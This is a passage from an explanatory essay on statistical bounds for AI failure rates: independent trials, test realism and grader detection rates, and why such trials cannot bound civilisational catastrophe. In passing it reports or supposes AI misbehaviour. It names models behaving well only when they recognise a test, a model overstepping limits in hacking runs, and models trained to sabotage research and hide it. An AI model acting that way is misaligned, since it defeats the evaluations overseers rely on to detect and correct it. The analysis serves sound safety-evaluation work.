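| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Like the belief-function version, this bound meets the validity criterion and is higher when data are scarce. One failure in 300 trials would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The required number of tests is hard to reach when the acceptable rate is tiny. A company may be able to run three million short questions, but three million day-long tasks would take more than 8,000 years unless it ran many copies at once.

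The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a company runs 30 tasks ten times each without a failure, and the model always does the same thing when a task is repeated. The 300 results then count as only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%.

Test conditions have to match those in use. If 1% of real situations are unlike anything in the tests, the model could fail in all of them, and 300 clean trials would only bound the overall failure rate at about 2%. More trials of the same kind would never bring that bound below 1%. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test creates this gap deliberately.

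Finally, the bound depends on graders noticing failures. If they catch a share d of them, the bound becomes 3/(nd), where n is the number of trials. With a detection rate of 20%, 300 apparently clean trials support a bound of 5%. If d could be close to zero, the trials support no useful bound, which is why METR's doubt that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk is important.

### Why this cannot bound the risk of a single catastrophe

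A catastrophe that affects all of civilisation meets none of these conditions. There is only one civilisation, and nobody can repeat the arrival of powerful AI to see how often it causes a catastrophe.

If each year counts as a trial, four years without a catastrophe would give a 95% upper bound of 53% per year, which is too high to exclude either the sceptics' estimates or those of the concerned group. The bound also assumes that the years are independent and that AI in future years will be like AI in the past four. But developers are trying to make AI far more capable, and we can learn little about a model that could cause a catastrophe from one that is too weak to do so.

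Nor could anyone record the failure if it killed everyone, which is the gap that researchers found in the collider argument.

Satisfying the validity criterion would therefore require a forecaster to leave nearly all belief uncommitted between catastrophe and safety. This accurately reflects the absence of trials, but it gives a government nothing to act on. Any narrower conclusion has to come from theory, judgment or comparison with other events, and these sources have no known error rates.

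### Claims that trials can support

Narrower claims about AI systems can meet the conditions. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 overstepped the limits in nine of the 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is 10% to 36%, which is enough to conclude without a prior that the behaviour was common in that set-up.

The same method applies to detection rates. Anthropic's wider search of its transcripts found all four known incidents, which gives a 95% lower bound of 47% on the share of such incidents that the search would find. If the search found only 47%, the transcripts would probably contain another four or five. Even the 47% is optimistic, because the company already knew about those four.

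Researchers could get a better figure by planting incidents or training models to misbehave. If they trained 30 models to sabotage research and a test caught all 30, the lower bound on the test's detection rate would be 90%. A company that released only models that passed could then expect to release at most 10% of dangerous models of that kind, however common they were. To match the 4σ rule's 0.227%, the test would have to catch about 1,300 such models without missing any.

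The bound covers only the kinds of misbehaviour the researchers trained into the models, and a model that developed its own motive for sabotage might hide it better. The risk that remains after a clean test still depends on the prior.

The share of precautions that are needless also depends on the prior. Suppose a company delays every model that it cannot show to be safe through testing. If one in ten of those models is dangerous, the company will delay nine safe models for each dangerous one. By comparison, there are about 25,000 needless manoeuvres for each collision when S is 200 metres. If only one in a million of the delayed models is dangerous, NASA's objection applies fully.
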